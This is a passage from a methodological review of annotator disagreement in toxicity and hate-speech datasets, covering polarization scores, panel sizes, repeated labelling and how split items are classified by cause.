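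A longer scale shows more of the distribution's shape, but different populations can still produce the same shape. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that none of their datasets had enough ratings per item to show how any one item's ratings were distributed. In their simulations, they assumed that opinion follows a bell curve and that everyone beyond the ends of the scale chooses the end point. If such a curve is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 3, about 31% of annotators choose each end of a five-point scale and about 13% choose each point in between. The nDFU is then 0.59, although the underlying opinions have a single peak.

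### Near-ties on lopsided items

A comment that most people agree on can also produce a near-tie. Suppose each annotator independently says "toxic" with probability 0.8. Five annotators then give three "toxic" labels with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%, and two with probability 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 5.1%, so the vote splits 3 to 2 one way or the other in 25.6% of cases. In 5.8% of cases the majority labels the comment "not toxic", contrary to the wider population.

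These accidental near-ties can outnumber the real ones, because most comments in a typical dataset do not divide people evenly. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 comments, 900 have an 80% chance of a "toxic" label from each annotator and the other 100 have a 50% chance. With five annotators per comment, about 230 of the 900 and 62 of the 100 would end in a 3–2 vote. A researcher who collected the 3–2 votes to study polarization would mostly be reading comments that 80% of people consider toxic.

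More annotators help a great deal here. With 20 annotators, if any split from 8–12 to 12–8 counts as a near-tie, only about 29 of the lopsided comments are near-ties, compared with 74 of the evenly divisive ones. The larger panel helps identify comments that divide people evenly, but it can't show whether those people hold firm views or are guessing.

### Scores from a handful of ratings

Small panels also inflate the polarization scores. If five annotators rate a comment 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, nDFU is 0.33, because the histogram has no 4s and its bar for 5 is a third as tall as its peak. If the annotator who chose 5 had chosen 4, the score would be 0. The Opposition Index is even more sensitive. On a scale from 0 to 2, the ratings 0, 0, 0 and 2 score 0.5, half the maximum, because of one rating that may have been a misclick. With nine 0s and one 2, the score would be 0.2.

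With three annotators on that scale, the index can only be 0, 0.44 or 0.67. Zhang and Çöltekin kept offensive-language items with as few as three annotations, and the average was four. They caution that with so few ratings, some values occur often for purely combinatorial reasons.

Chance alone can create a second peak when few people rate a comment. Suppose the whole population's ratings of a comment would fall in the proportions 1:2:4:2:1, which have a single peak and an nDFU of 0. Working through every possible set of five ratings shows that 39% of samples have an nDFU above 0, so a researcher who treated every positive score as polarization would flag about two in five comments of this kind. Averaging over many such comments doesn't remove the error, because the score can't fall below 0 and chance can therefore only raise it.

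### "Inherent" polarization

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos draw a stronger conclusion from small panels. They propose that some comments have "inherent" polarization, which no grouping of the annotators could explain, whether by gender, politics or something nobody recorded, such as who had eaten lunch. To measure it, they search for the least polarized group among a comment's annotators:

inherent polarization = the smallest nDFU of any subset of three or more annotators

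They regard a comment's polarization as explainable in principle if some subset has an nDFU of 0. If every subset is polarized, they call the remaining polarization inherent.

They applied this to four datasets: a toxicity collection by Kumar and colleagues with about five ratings per comment, a hate-speech collection by Sap's team (not *Social Bias Frames*) with five or six, and the two parts of DICES, with about 73 and 123 ratings per conversation. They checked every subset of the small panels and drew 1,000 random partitions of the DICES annotators. Inherent polarization was often above 0 in the two collections with small panels, sometimes reaching 1, but it was 0 for every DICES conversation.

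The definition guarantees a score of 0 once a panel is large enough, so the two explanations Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos offer aren't needed. They suspect that the small panels lack members of a hidden group whose presence would explain the split, and they point out that DICES conversations are less polarized to begin with.

On a five-point scale, any set of seven or more ratings includes three that together have an nDFU of 0, however much the annotators disagree. Three ratings have an nDFU of 0 when they form a single peak, which happens if all three match, if two match and the third is next to them on the scale, or if they occupy three neighbouring points. A set without such a trio has at most two ratings at any point, none next to a pair, and no three neighbouring points all occupied. The largest set that meets these conditions is 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, and it is the only one of that size. Adding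 a seventh rating always creates a trio, because another 1, 3 or 5 makes three of a kind and a 2 or 4 is next to a pair.

DICES reaches this point with even fewer annotators. Aroyo and colleagues offered only the answers "No", "Yes" and "Unsure", and with three possible answers, any five ratings contain a single-peaked trio. If 60 annotators answered "No" and 60 answered "Yes", inherent polarization would still be 0 because any three people who answered "No" agree with one another, although their agreement doesn't explain why the other 60 answered "Yes".

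As a check, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos drew panels of 5 to 50 annotators from DICES and again found 0. With three possible answers, the result had to be 0, so it does not support their interpretation that DICES is less polarized.

With five ratings on a five-point scale, only three sets of ratings (1,1,3,3,5; 1,1,3,5,5; and 1,3,3,5,5) have any inherent polarization under the published formula, and each scores 0.5. If annotators chose points at random, one of these sets would appear in 2.9% of comments. Yet the paper describes a large section of the comments in Kumar's collection as having polarization that no group can explain. One possible reason is that the calculation divided each comment's annotators into groups of at least three. Five people can't form two such groups, so it would have returned the comment's ordinary nDFU.

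The contrast between the datasets follows largely from the number of ratings per item and the number of points on the scale, so it is weak evidence either for hidden groups or for disagreement that isn't tied to any group.

### How many annotators are enough

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also estimate how many annotators a study needs. They drew 30 random panels at each of several increasing sizes and measured how much the average polarization varied between panels. The variation fell quickly at first and only slightly beyond about 20 annotators, so they conclude that no more than 20 per comment are necessary.

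That number is based on DICES. The other two collections have too few ratings per comment to show what happens beyond five or six, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say they can't assess whether the result generalizes. DICES consists of chatbot conversations, most of them unpolarized, rated with three possible answers. A five-point scale has more bars to estimate, and strongly disputed comments may behave differently.

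Their method attributes polarization to groups across a whole dataset, where errors on individual comments partly average out, but 20 annotators are still a small sample for judging a single comment. If half the population considers a comment toxic, the share in a panel of 20 will typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points, compared with 22 points for a panel of five and 5 points for a panel of 100. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the panel size, so each added annotator reduces it by less than the one before. Stopping at 20 is a reasonable compromise between cost and precision, but the gains don't drop sharply at that point.

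Researchers with other aims have reached different conclusions about how many ratings each item needs. Homan and colleagues found that five to ten responses per item are too few for many common tests of whether one AI model outperforms another. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings. For a score based on the gap between a model's ratings and people's, the best design on DICES used 40 ratings per item when they resampled each item's ratings separately, and 100 when they resampled whole annotators, whose habits carry over from one item to the next. On Kumar's toxicity data, the best design used 9 ratings per item when they resampled each item's ratings separately, and 20 in a simulation that kept batches of comments with their own annotators. Since Kumar's data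 has only about five real ratings per comment, the larger simulated panels mostly contain repeats of them.

A single rating per comment was the most efficient choice for toxicity labeling when the score compared only majority labels. A team that wants to rank two classifiers may benefit from collecting one label for each of many comments, but those labels would contain no information about polarization.

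### Pooling items

When each comment has too few ratings, combining the ratings of many comments can hide the splits a researcher is looking for. Suppose ten women and ten men rate two jokes, one about women and one about men. The women all give the joke about women a 5 and the joke about men a 1, and the men do the reverse. Gender completely explains the split on each joke, but women and men both average 3 across the two jokes.

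Pooling the ratings for the two jokes gives ten 1s and ten 5s from the women and the same from the men. Both groups then have the same average, and each looks as divided as the whole panel, so the difference between them disappears. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos demonstrate this cancellation with simulated ratings and advise against ever pooling ratings across comments. They instead compute a score for each comment and average the scores. This avoids the cancellation, but chance still inflates nDFU in small panels.

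Pooling ratings across comments can also make annotators look polarized when they agree. If everyone rates one comment 1 and another 5, the combined histogram has two equal peaks.

The damage from pooling depends on whether the splits all run in the same direction. If one group were stricter on every comment, its ratings would also be higher in the pooled data, and the extra ratings would make the difference easier to detect. But a researcher usually doesn't know the directions in advance.

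### Information that separates the causes

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) illustrate what further data can add by imagining two annotators who label statements as offensive or not, and later label them again.

| Statement | Annotator A, both rounds | Annotator B, both rounds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | offensive, offensive | not, not | different standards |
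| "Whatever you say, boss." | offensive, offensive | not, not | B misses the sarcasm |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | offensive, not | not, offensive | ambiguity |
| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | not, not | offensive, not | B slips once |

In the first round, every statement gets one vote each way, so the four causes look identical. Repeated labels show that answers to the last two statements are unstable, but they can't distinguish the first two from each other, because both annotators give the same label each time.

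Asking annotators to label the same comment again also distinguishes coin flipping from firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier label, equals τ/2. This difference is 0 for coin flippers, who contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, and 0.5 for firm camps, whose members never contradict themselves. Even with only five annotators, coin flipping is an unlikely explanation if all five repeat their first answer, since it would produce that result only 3.1% of the time. This assumes that they judge the comment afresh rather than remember their first answer.

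Two labels per person don't fully determine how annotators' tendencies to say "toxic" are distributed. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) treats each person as a coin with an unknown bias. It shows that t flips per coin reveal only the first t moments of the distribution of biases (the averages of the bias, its square and so on up to the power t). One label per person therefore reveals only the mean, and two add the variance. Suppose half the annotators say "toxic" a quarter of the time and the other half say it three quarters of the time. This population has the same mean and variance as one in which three quarters of annotators say "toxic" half the time, an eighth always say it and an eighth never do. Telling the two populations apart takes four labels per person and a large number of people.

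Repeated labels can't rule out a misreading of the instructions either, so Saravanan and colleagues include different rubrics and readings of the task in τ. Researchers can find such cases by asking annotators for their reasons. In the example from Chew and colleagues, annotator B reviews the labels and rejects the one for "Whatever you say, boss." but stands by the one for "You're being ridiculous."

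The annotators of *ToxiREX* reviewed their disagreements, correcting errors and accepting some differing answers as equally right. Before the review, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Afterward, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They classed most of the remaining disagreements as subjective, but these usually arose because they had interpreted the comment differently, which is closer to ambiguity than to a clash of standards.

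Annotators' attributes, such as gender or politics, can show whether a split follows a social division. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that uses such groups to separate systematic disagreement from noise. It works on existing datasets and doesn't need written explanations. With small panels, though, a perfect match between group and label is weak evidence. If three women and two men label comments by flipping coins, all the women will choose one label and both men the other on an average of 6.25% of comments. Testing more attributes produces more of these accidental matches.

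The same annotators' labels on other items can reveal habits. Someone who called a presidential joke toxic may call most comments toxic, which would make the label weak evidence about the joke. Annotators who take the same side on one political joke after another may form a latent group. Researchers can check for these patterns only if the dataset keeps a persistent identifier for each annotator, which public datasets often omit, according to Pandita and colleagues.

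Generalizability theory divides the variation in ratings among its sources. According to a Council of Europe text on the theory, an analyst with only one rating per person per item can estimate how strict each person is and how harmful each item seems on average. The remaining variation combines each person's particular reaction to an item with random error, and the analyst can't separate the two. If a normally lenient annotator marks one joke as toxic, the annotator may have found it unusually offensive or may have misclicked. Their ratings of other items can't settle which, and the direct way to find out is to ask them to rate the joke again.

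## Close reading of items on which annotators split

When annotators split on a comment, researchers can read it themselves and judge whether both answers are defensible. They can seldom ask the annotators to rate it again once the dataset is finished, because most crowd workers are anonymous. A few teams have done such close readings systematically.

### Sixty Wikipedia comments

Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, relabeled 1,983 Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's published toxicity dataset. They left out comments that Jigsaw's raters had found severely toxic, so the set has many borderline cases. The new annotators were master's students in data science, mostly aged 19 to 26 and from Eastern Europe. Each student labeled about 200 comments in one and a half to two hours, or roughly half a minute per comment,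 including time to mark vulgar words and the targets of abuse. Most comments received five labels. A comment counted as toxic if it was an insult or incited hatred or violence.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57, close to the 0.51 that Sap and colleagues reported for offensiveness. To find out why annotators disagreed, Pachinger and colleagues read 60 comments that three students had labeled toxic and two had labeled not toxic, and noted every factor that seemed relevant.

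| Factor | Comments out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Debatable whether it is an insult | 41 |
| Target is not a person | 12 |
| Definitely an insult | 6 |
| Debatable whether it incites hatred or violence | 5 |
| Toxic words appear in a quotation | 5 |
| Tells the target to leave the conversation | 5 |
| Definitely not toxic | 4 |
| Missing context | 4 |
| Particularly long | 4 |
| Directed at the writer's own self | 3 |
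| Spam | 2 |
| Definitely incites hatred or violence | 1 |

Pachinger and colleagues found subjective elements, mostly mild or borderline toxicity, in 46 of the 60 comments. The counts for all categories add up to 92 because some comments fall into more than one.

One of their examples is a comment telling another Wikipedia editor to be quiet. The writer adds that it doesn't matter whether the editor is a troll, because "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous". The comment counts as debatable, and also as having a non-human target because its harshest words describe the edits. Pachinger and colleagues argue that people usually see attacks on things as milder than attacks on people, which leaves more room for interpretation.

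A less generous explanation is that the two students who disagreed misapplied their instructions. These defined an insult as a comment with the recognizable goal of "disparaging the addressee or the object of reference", and let students mark a target that was neither a person nor a group. Calling someone's edits ridiculous disparages the edits, so the comment is toxic on a strict reading of that definition, even if the two students sincerely thought it normal for Wikipedia editors to criticize each other's work. The researchers classed the comment as subjective without knowing what either student was thinking.

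The researchers thought only one answer was right for 11 of the 60 comments (18%). They judged seven of these definitely toxic, so the two dissenting students had made a mistake. They judged the other four definitely not toxic, so three of the five students were wrong and majority vote would have produced a false label. With a sample this small, the share among all comments that split three to two in favor of toxic could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%. It could also differ for comments that split the other way, which the team did not analyze.

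Clear mistakes were more common when the students marked vulgar words. Of 50 passages that three students had marked and two had not, Pachinger and colleagues judged 10 unambiguously vulgar and 6 clearly not vulgar, a total of 32%. A word is easy to overlook in a long comment, which may explain some of the difference.

Pachinger and colleagues conclude that five annotations per comment are enough to distinguish meaningful disagreement from inconsistency. But all 60 of their comments had the same three-to-two vote, and the researchers could tell the debatable ones from the mistakes only by reading them.

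### Tweets sorted by cause

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, applied the same approach to a much larger set of 2,574 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labeled each tweet offensive or not offensive, splitting three to two on 1,518 tweets and four to one on 1,056. A trained linguist assigned each tweet to one of four main causes of disagreement and refined the categories along the way.

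"Sloppy annotation" covers labels that are clearly wrong, such as "offensive" for a tweet about art across the world. "Ambiguity" covers figurative and indirect language, including sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions and reported speech, as in "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence." "Missing information" applies when annotators lack something they need to understand the text, as with the tweet "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:", which introduces something they never saw. "Subjectivity" covers divisive opinions, threats and swearing, as in "2nd wave about to be a bitch", where some people find the swear word offensive and others barely notice it.

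| Main cause | Three-to-two splits | Single dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 (66%) | 703 (67%) |
| Ambiguity | 302 (20%) | 201 (19%) |
| Missing information | 218 (14%) | 142 (13%) |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 (0.1%) | 10 (0.9%) |

About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement, and the table counts only the one the linguist considered most likely. Subjectivity was the category most often combined with another, usually missing information.

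Sloppy annotation was more common among single dissenters, but the other causes of disagreement appeared in almost the same proportions in close and lopsided votes. The same things may divide annotators in both cases. With only five annotators, chance also moves tweets between the two groups. But the coding rules alone could have produced this similarity, because they rely heavily on features of the text that are unrelated to the vote.

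Sandri and colleagues' guidelines assign a tweet to the swearing subtype if it contains words such as "crap" or "moron", and to the missing-context subtype if it contains a link, mentions another user or has a pronoun with no clear referent. A tweet addressed to another user that reads "Freaking love it" got one vote for "offensive" and four against. They attribute the disagreement to missing context. A misclick would explain the vote at least as well, but when a tweet has any of the listed features, disagreement caused by a careless label is likely to be attributed to something else.

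The largest subtype, "personal bias", has a similar problem. Sandri and colleagues break down 1,755 tweets by subtype in their classifier tests, and 729 of them are labelled personal bias, compared with 427 for swearing. The guidelines apply the label to tweets that contain words like "racist", "clown" or "liar", or that give opinions on disputed matters such as masks. In a collection about Covid-19, an election and Black Lives Matter, many tweets will qualify whether or not annotators disagree about them. Sandri and colleagues suggest that Biden supporters were reluctant to call attacks on Trump offensive, and vice versa, but they had no information about the workers' politics.

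The linguist coded only disputed tweets, so the coding cannot show whether the listed features are more common in them than in unanimous ones. One tweet consists of a swear word followed by "insanity", and all five workers called it offensive. If one of them had disagreed, the linguist could have given swearing as the reason under the guidelines.

Pachinger and colleagues compared disputed comments with unanimous ones for a different task, in which students marked the words that named the target of an insult. They read 30 comments where all five students had marked the same words and 30 where only three had. The target appeared more than once in 10 of the unanimous comments and 16 of the disputed ones, and there were other possible targets in 2 of the unanimous comments and 7 of the disputed ones. Repetition therefore seems to contribute to disagreement, but a third of the unanimous comments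 had it too. Someone who read only the disputed comments might have attributed the disagreement in all 16 to repetition.

Sandri and colleagues tested whether another person would assign the same causes of disagreement by having a second linguist code 200 tweets. The two linguists had written guidelines but still disagreed fairly often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, which the paper describes as moderate agreement. If that figure refers to the four main categories, and both linguists used them about as often as in the table, they chose the same cause for roughly four tweets in five.

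### One split, several classifications

The size of each category also depends on how a taxonomy divides the causes. Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, which is based on the literature, has four main groups: differences between raters, problems with the comment, unclear instructions and randomness. It gives no counts, but many of the tweets that Sandri and colleagues studied would fall under different headings in it.

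Swearing is the most important example. Sandri and colleagues treat a split over a swear word as subjective because people differ in how offensive they find the word. Zhang and colleagues say that some raters use swear words as a shortcut, which they classify as a working habit because these raters might judge the comment differently if they read it properly. They note that other raters do consider such words toxic in any context. A three-to-two vote on a tweet with a swear word could therefore reflect either the shortcut or a real difference in how offensive people find the word.

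Sandri and colleagues treat missing context as a property of the tweet, while Zhang and colleagues place it under unclear instructions, since the task's designers chose what to show. Sandri and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for vague instructions. If the instructions never explained whether insults to politicians count, the resulting splits would probably be labeled as subjectivity in that taxonomy.

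Zhang and colleagues also describe a kind of subjectivity that may be undesirable. Their example is a sports fan who finds an insult toxic only when it targets their own team. An annotator who considers "clown" offensive for one presidential candidate and harmless for the other could be showing the same bias. That is a stable personal standard, so "subjective" seems the right word. But if the instructions define offensiveness without regard to party, at least one of those labels is wrong. Some of the tweets under "personal bias" may therefore be both subjective and mislabeled.

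### Words that go with disagreement

Computational studies avoid relying on one reader's judgment by looking for wording that predicts a split. Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini (2025), in *Is a bunch of words enough to detect disagreement in hateful content?*, worked with four datasets of hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive language, including the tweets that Sandri and colleagues used. For each word in a new text, their program finds words used in similar contexts in the training data and checks whether these came from unanimous or disputed items. It then scores the word from −1 (linked to disagreement) to 1 (linked to agreement) and combines the scores to predict whether annotators will disagree about the text.

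The same word can be linked to agreement or disagreement among annotators, depending on its context. The score for "Muslim" was linked to agreement in "As a Muslim, I welcome #Brexit", where the word describes the writer, but to disagreement in "You can always go to those Muslim bastions of freedom", which sounds sarcastic. In the Brexit tweets, "invasion" was among the words most strongly linked to disagreement, while "immigrant" was among those linked to agreement, so the topic alone evidently doesn't divide annotators.

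Other results are harder to interpret. "Vote" is a sign of agreement in the Brexit tweets but of disagreement in the American ones. For conversations with chatbots, the top words for disagreement include "compatriots", "throw" and "reverse", which look more like accidents of a small dataset than sources of conflict. The method's predictions are also only modestly accurate. Its best version had an average F1 score between 0.57 and 0.70, depending on the dataset, where 1 would be perfect. F1 combines the share of a program's predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds, and Rizzi and colleagues averaged the scores for agreement and disagreement.

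An earlier method, from *Integrated Gradients as Proxy of Disagreement in Hateful Content* (Astorino, Rizzi and Fersini, 2023), trains one model to recognize hate and measures how much each word contributes to its decision. A second model uses the most influential words to predict disagreement. The method scored 0.56 to 0.71 on the same four datasets. In the Brexit data, 70% of the tweets it got wrong had contained user mentions or links that the dataset omits. Astorino and colleagues take this as a sign that missing information matters, but they don't report how many of the correctly predicted tweets had the same gaps.

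If every split were a random slip, equally likely on any text, wording could not predict disagreement. Even modest success at predicting it therefore rules out the simplest noise explanation, but not noise concentrated on difficult texts, where tired annotators may guess more often. Both methods also count a comment as disputed if a single annotator dissents, so they do not show which words lead to an even split.

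HateXplain offers more direct evidence of what annotators were looking at, because it required them to highlight the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues found that on 42.6% of the disputed posts in its test set, annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", and none chose "normal". For each pair of annotators on these posts, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% of the pairs who gave different labels, and some of these pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

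Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that carelessness is an unlikely explanation for these cases, since the annotators had noticed the same evidence. The average overlap between highlights was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.59) as for pairs who agreed (0.57), which fits their view that the annotators' thresholds differ. However, while the overlap is good evidence that annotators read the post, it is weak evidence that they understood it the same way. Two people can highlight the same slur while one takes the post as sincere and the other as a joke, or while one misunderstands the definition of hate speech.

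### Annotators who judge their own reasons

A stricter way to find errors is to ask annotators to explain their labels and later judge whether their explanations are valid. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a short text and decide whether it makes a given statement true, makes it false or leaves the question open. It used 500 pairs of text and statement, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

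In the first round, four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the anonymized reasons for each pair, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

One text states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. Four annotators judged whether this makes the statement "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5" true or false, or leaves it open. Two chose "open" because the text gives only a lower limit, and both stood by this later. A third chose "true", but in the second round all four rejected the reason given for it. The fourth chose "false" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, then rejected this reason too, although two of the others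 accepted it. Only "open" still had the support of annotators who had chosen it, so the apparent three-way disagreement came from two errors.

The annotators had given the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each distinct label once per pair, and this procedure rejected 129 of them, or 15%. Many pairs still had more than one valid label afterward, and the average was 1.5. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 pairs, but 129 rejected labels can affect at most 129 pairs, or 26%. The figure of 188 probably includes pairs where one annotator rejected a reason but another still defended the same label.

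The results also show that rare labels are not necessarily wrong. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, the top 100 included 42 errors, nearly three times as many as a random ranking would find. But more than half of the 100 were still judged valid by at least one annotator who had chosen them.

The procedure would need care with harmful content. Annotators who misunderstand the instructions will probably accept their own mistaken reasons a month later. Others may abandon a reasonable view after reading three objections to it, even anonymous ones. Answering "I don't know" in the second round also counts as failing to confirm the label, so some labels treated as errors may only reflect doubt. Letting the other annotators decide would be riskier. In the inference data, 236 labels failed this test because no reason given for them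 convinced at least two of the other three annotators. If annotators were judging whether a joke is offensive, the same rule could count a minority's sincere objection as an error.

Two follow-ups use the same kind of task. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to write and check the explanations for inference labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reanalyzes the four annotators' work, along with data on paraphrases, and finds that the annotators had different habits. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. Chew and colleagues apply self-checking to offensive language, but only in invented examples.

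The closest real example for harmful content is in *ToxiREX*, where three annotators reviewed their own labels on 47 English comments. They had originally disagreed in about 21 cases on whether the comment's message was negative, neutral or positive, and they attributed about 10 of these disagreements to error alone. They had disagreed in about 31 cases on whether the message concerned the past, present or future, but attributed only about 2 of these to error alone. The share of disagreements due to error can evidently vary widely between questions about the same comments. The review covered only comments that all three annotators considered toxic, so it gives no error rate for the basic question of whether a comment is harmful.

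### How many split items are mislabeled

Among items with three-to-two votes on harmful content, Pachinger and colleagues found clear errors in 18%, and Sandri and colleagues in 0.1%. Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Sandri and colleagues used data that had already passed strict quality control to remove unreliable workers, and their guidelines offered an explanation other than error for almost any tweet with a swear word, a link or a political opinion. Pachinger and colleagues noted when a comment had a definite answer, even if other factors also applied. The 18% figure is therefore the better guide, and 0.1% is best treated as a minimum.

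Both figures miss mistakes on borderline comments. If a student accidentally clicks "not toxic" on a comment that could reasonably go either way, a later reader will find the label defensible and call the comment subjective. Close reading cannot show whether the annotator had a reason for the label.

People who start by suspecting the labels find many more errors. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts whose labels differed from their classifier's predictions, and judged 335 (56%) to have labeling problems. This isn't an error rate for split items, because they chose the posts by that mismatch and not by annotator disagreement. One problem they describe is an inconsistent boundary between hate speech and offensive language. Muhumuza and colleagues attribute disagreement at the same boundary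 to annotators' different values. Reading the posts won't settle which team is right unless the annotation instructions clearly defined the boundary.

People who agree on what a comment means can still label it differently if they define toxicity differently. Pachinger and colleagues also read 50 comments that were classed as neither toxic nor vulgar in their own dataset but that Jigsaw's raters had called toxic. They judged 14 to be truly non-toxic, which would make Jigsaw's labels wrong. Another 8, including accusations of lying, were toxic only under a broader definition than theirs, so the labels in each dataset could be right under its own definition.

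The readers' backgrounds also affect how they explain a disagreement. Sandri and colleagues, who work in Italy, list a tweet in nonstandard English about Black customers being watched in stores as an example of missing information, because its spelling and dialect could confuse annotators. Someone who writes that way would find nothing missing. A second reader with the same training may well make the same mistake, so a high kappa would not rule it out.

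With these reservations, the evidence suggests that one side mislabeled roughly one in five closely split comments, with a plausible range of one in ten to three in ten. The majority was wrong on 4 of the 60 comments, or 7%. These estimates come from a single sample of yes-or-no votes, which can't show whether opinions were polarized.

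## Experiments that repeat or change the labelling task

Asking the same annotators to label the same items again is a more direct test than close reading, which can't show whether they would stand by their labels. Many will change sides if the split is noise, but few will if it comes from different standards.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers seldom measure how often annotators give the same label when they see an item again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported this within-annotator consistency. Where the interval was clear, annotators usually repeated the task within a single session, so they may have remembered their first answer. In two papers that compared intervals, annotators were less consistent when the gap was longer.

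In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers in the United States each label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart. They took 50 items from each of four datasets, choosing ones on which the original annotators had disagreed strongly. One dataset consisted of tweets to mark as offensive or not, from the same collection that Sandri and colleagues sorted by cause of disagreement. The other three were for tasks unrelated to harm: sentiment, natural language inference and anaphora (deciding whether a word such as "it" refers to anything).

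| Task | Same person, asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 74.4% agree | 68.3% agree |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Natural language inference | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% |

On the tweets, people contradicted their own earlier label 25.6% of the time and another person's label 31.7% of the time. By Saravanan and colleagues' reasoning, only the difference of 6.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the disagreement, reflects lasting differences between people. That difference was more than twice as large for natural language inference, which many researchers consider the more objective task. An earlier hate speech experiment by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), with workers from the same platform and a similar interval between labels, found that people repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% on the tweets.

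Carelessness is a poor explanation for the other four fifths. All 16 workers were about equally consistent, between 67.5% and 81.5% over the four tasks, so a few bad workers can't explain it. People may waver over a tweet close to their own limit, or read a sarcastic tweet differently on another day. These workers often changed their labels, which people in two firm camps would rarely do.

The tweets were also less divisive than their selection suggests. If 31.7% of pairs disagree, the typical vote is about 80 to 20, whereas with an even split about half of all pairs would disagree. This is expected when researchers pick items that divided a small panel, because many near-ties occur by chance on items that most people would label the same way. The new workers may also have had more similar views than the original ones.

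Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to identify the cause of each disagreement by measuring whether people agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. They expected tweets on which people disagreed with each other but not with themselves to be subjective, and tweets on which people disagreed with both to be ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled. Nine of the 50 tweets (18%) fell into the first group and 15 (30%) into the second. However, each tweet's consistency was measured with only 16 people, so chance would typically move it by about 11 percentage points, enough to put many tweets in the wrong group.

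To check the sorting, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed on the offensive tweets (Cohen's kappa was 0.26), and across the four tasks their final classifications were not significantly related to either kind of agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues conclude that they failed to separate subjectivity from ambiguity. The result is also a reason to be wary of close reading, because the researchers' judgement that an item was subjective did not predict whether annotators would stick to their labels.

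Annotators who are supervised more closely seem to be more consistent. In *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) had native speakers label Slovenian tweets as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. The annotators had written guidelines and continuous support, and each saw some tweets twice. They repeated their own label 88% of the time (alpha 0.79) and matched a colleague's 79% of the time (alpha 0.60). Lasting differences between annotators therefore make up 9 of the 21 points of disagreement, or about 43%. The researchers did not select disputed tweets, so easy cases raise both agreement rates.

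None of these studies reports consistency separately for polarized items. Abercrombie and colleagues come closest, but their workers gave only yes-or-no labels, which can't reveal opposed camps. A proper test would collect ratings on a longer scale, find the items whose ratings form two separate peaks, and ask the same people to rate those items again.

### Changing the question

Annotators who never change their minds may still disagree because they are answering different questions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Someone studying what the public finds hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform that wants a classifier to enforce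 its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most teams have never chosen between the two, and so have produced labels that neither measure opinion nor follow a rule.

In one experiment, three randomly assigned groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Each group got different instructions.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
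|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement from 26% to 6%. The disagreement they removed had arisen because the question left annotators to supply their own standard. Annotators who were asked about "criteria" and given only a short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their personal feelings, and the posts that divided each group did not differ systematically.

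The annotators with guidelines presumably had the same range of opinions as the others, but they weren't asked to give them. The guidelines may also have reduced disagreement in other ways, since a rule about quotations or sarcasm settles how to read an ambiguous post, and a long document may make people work more carefully. The experiment therefore shows how much disagreement good instructions can remove, but not that all of that disagreement was subjective.

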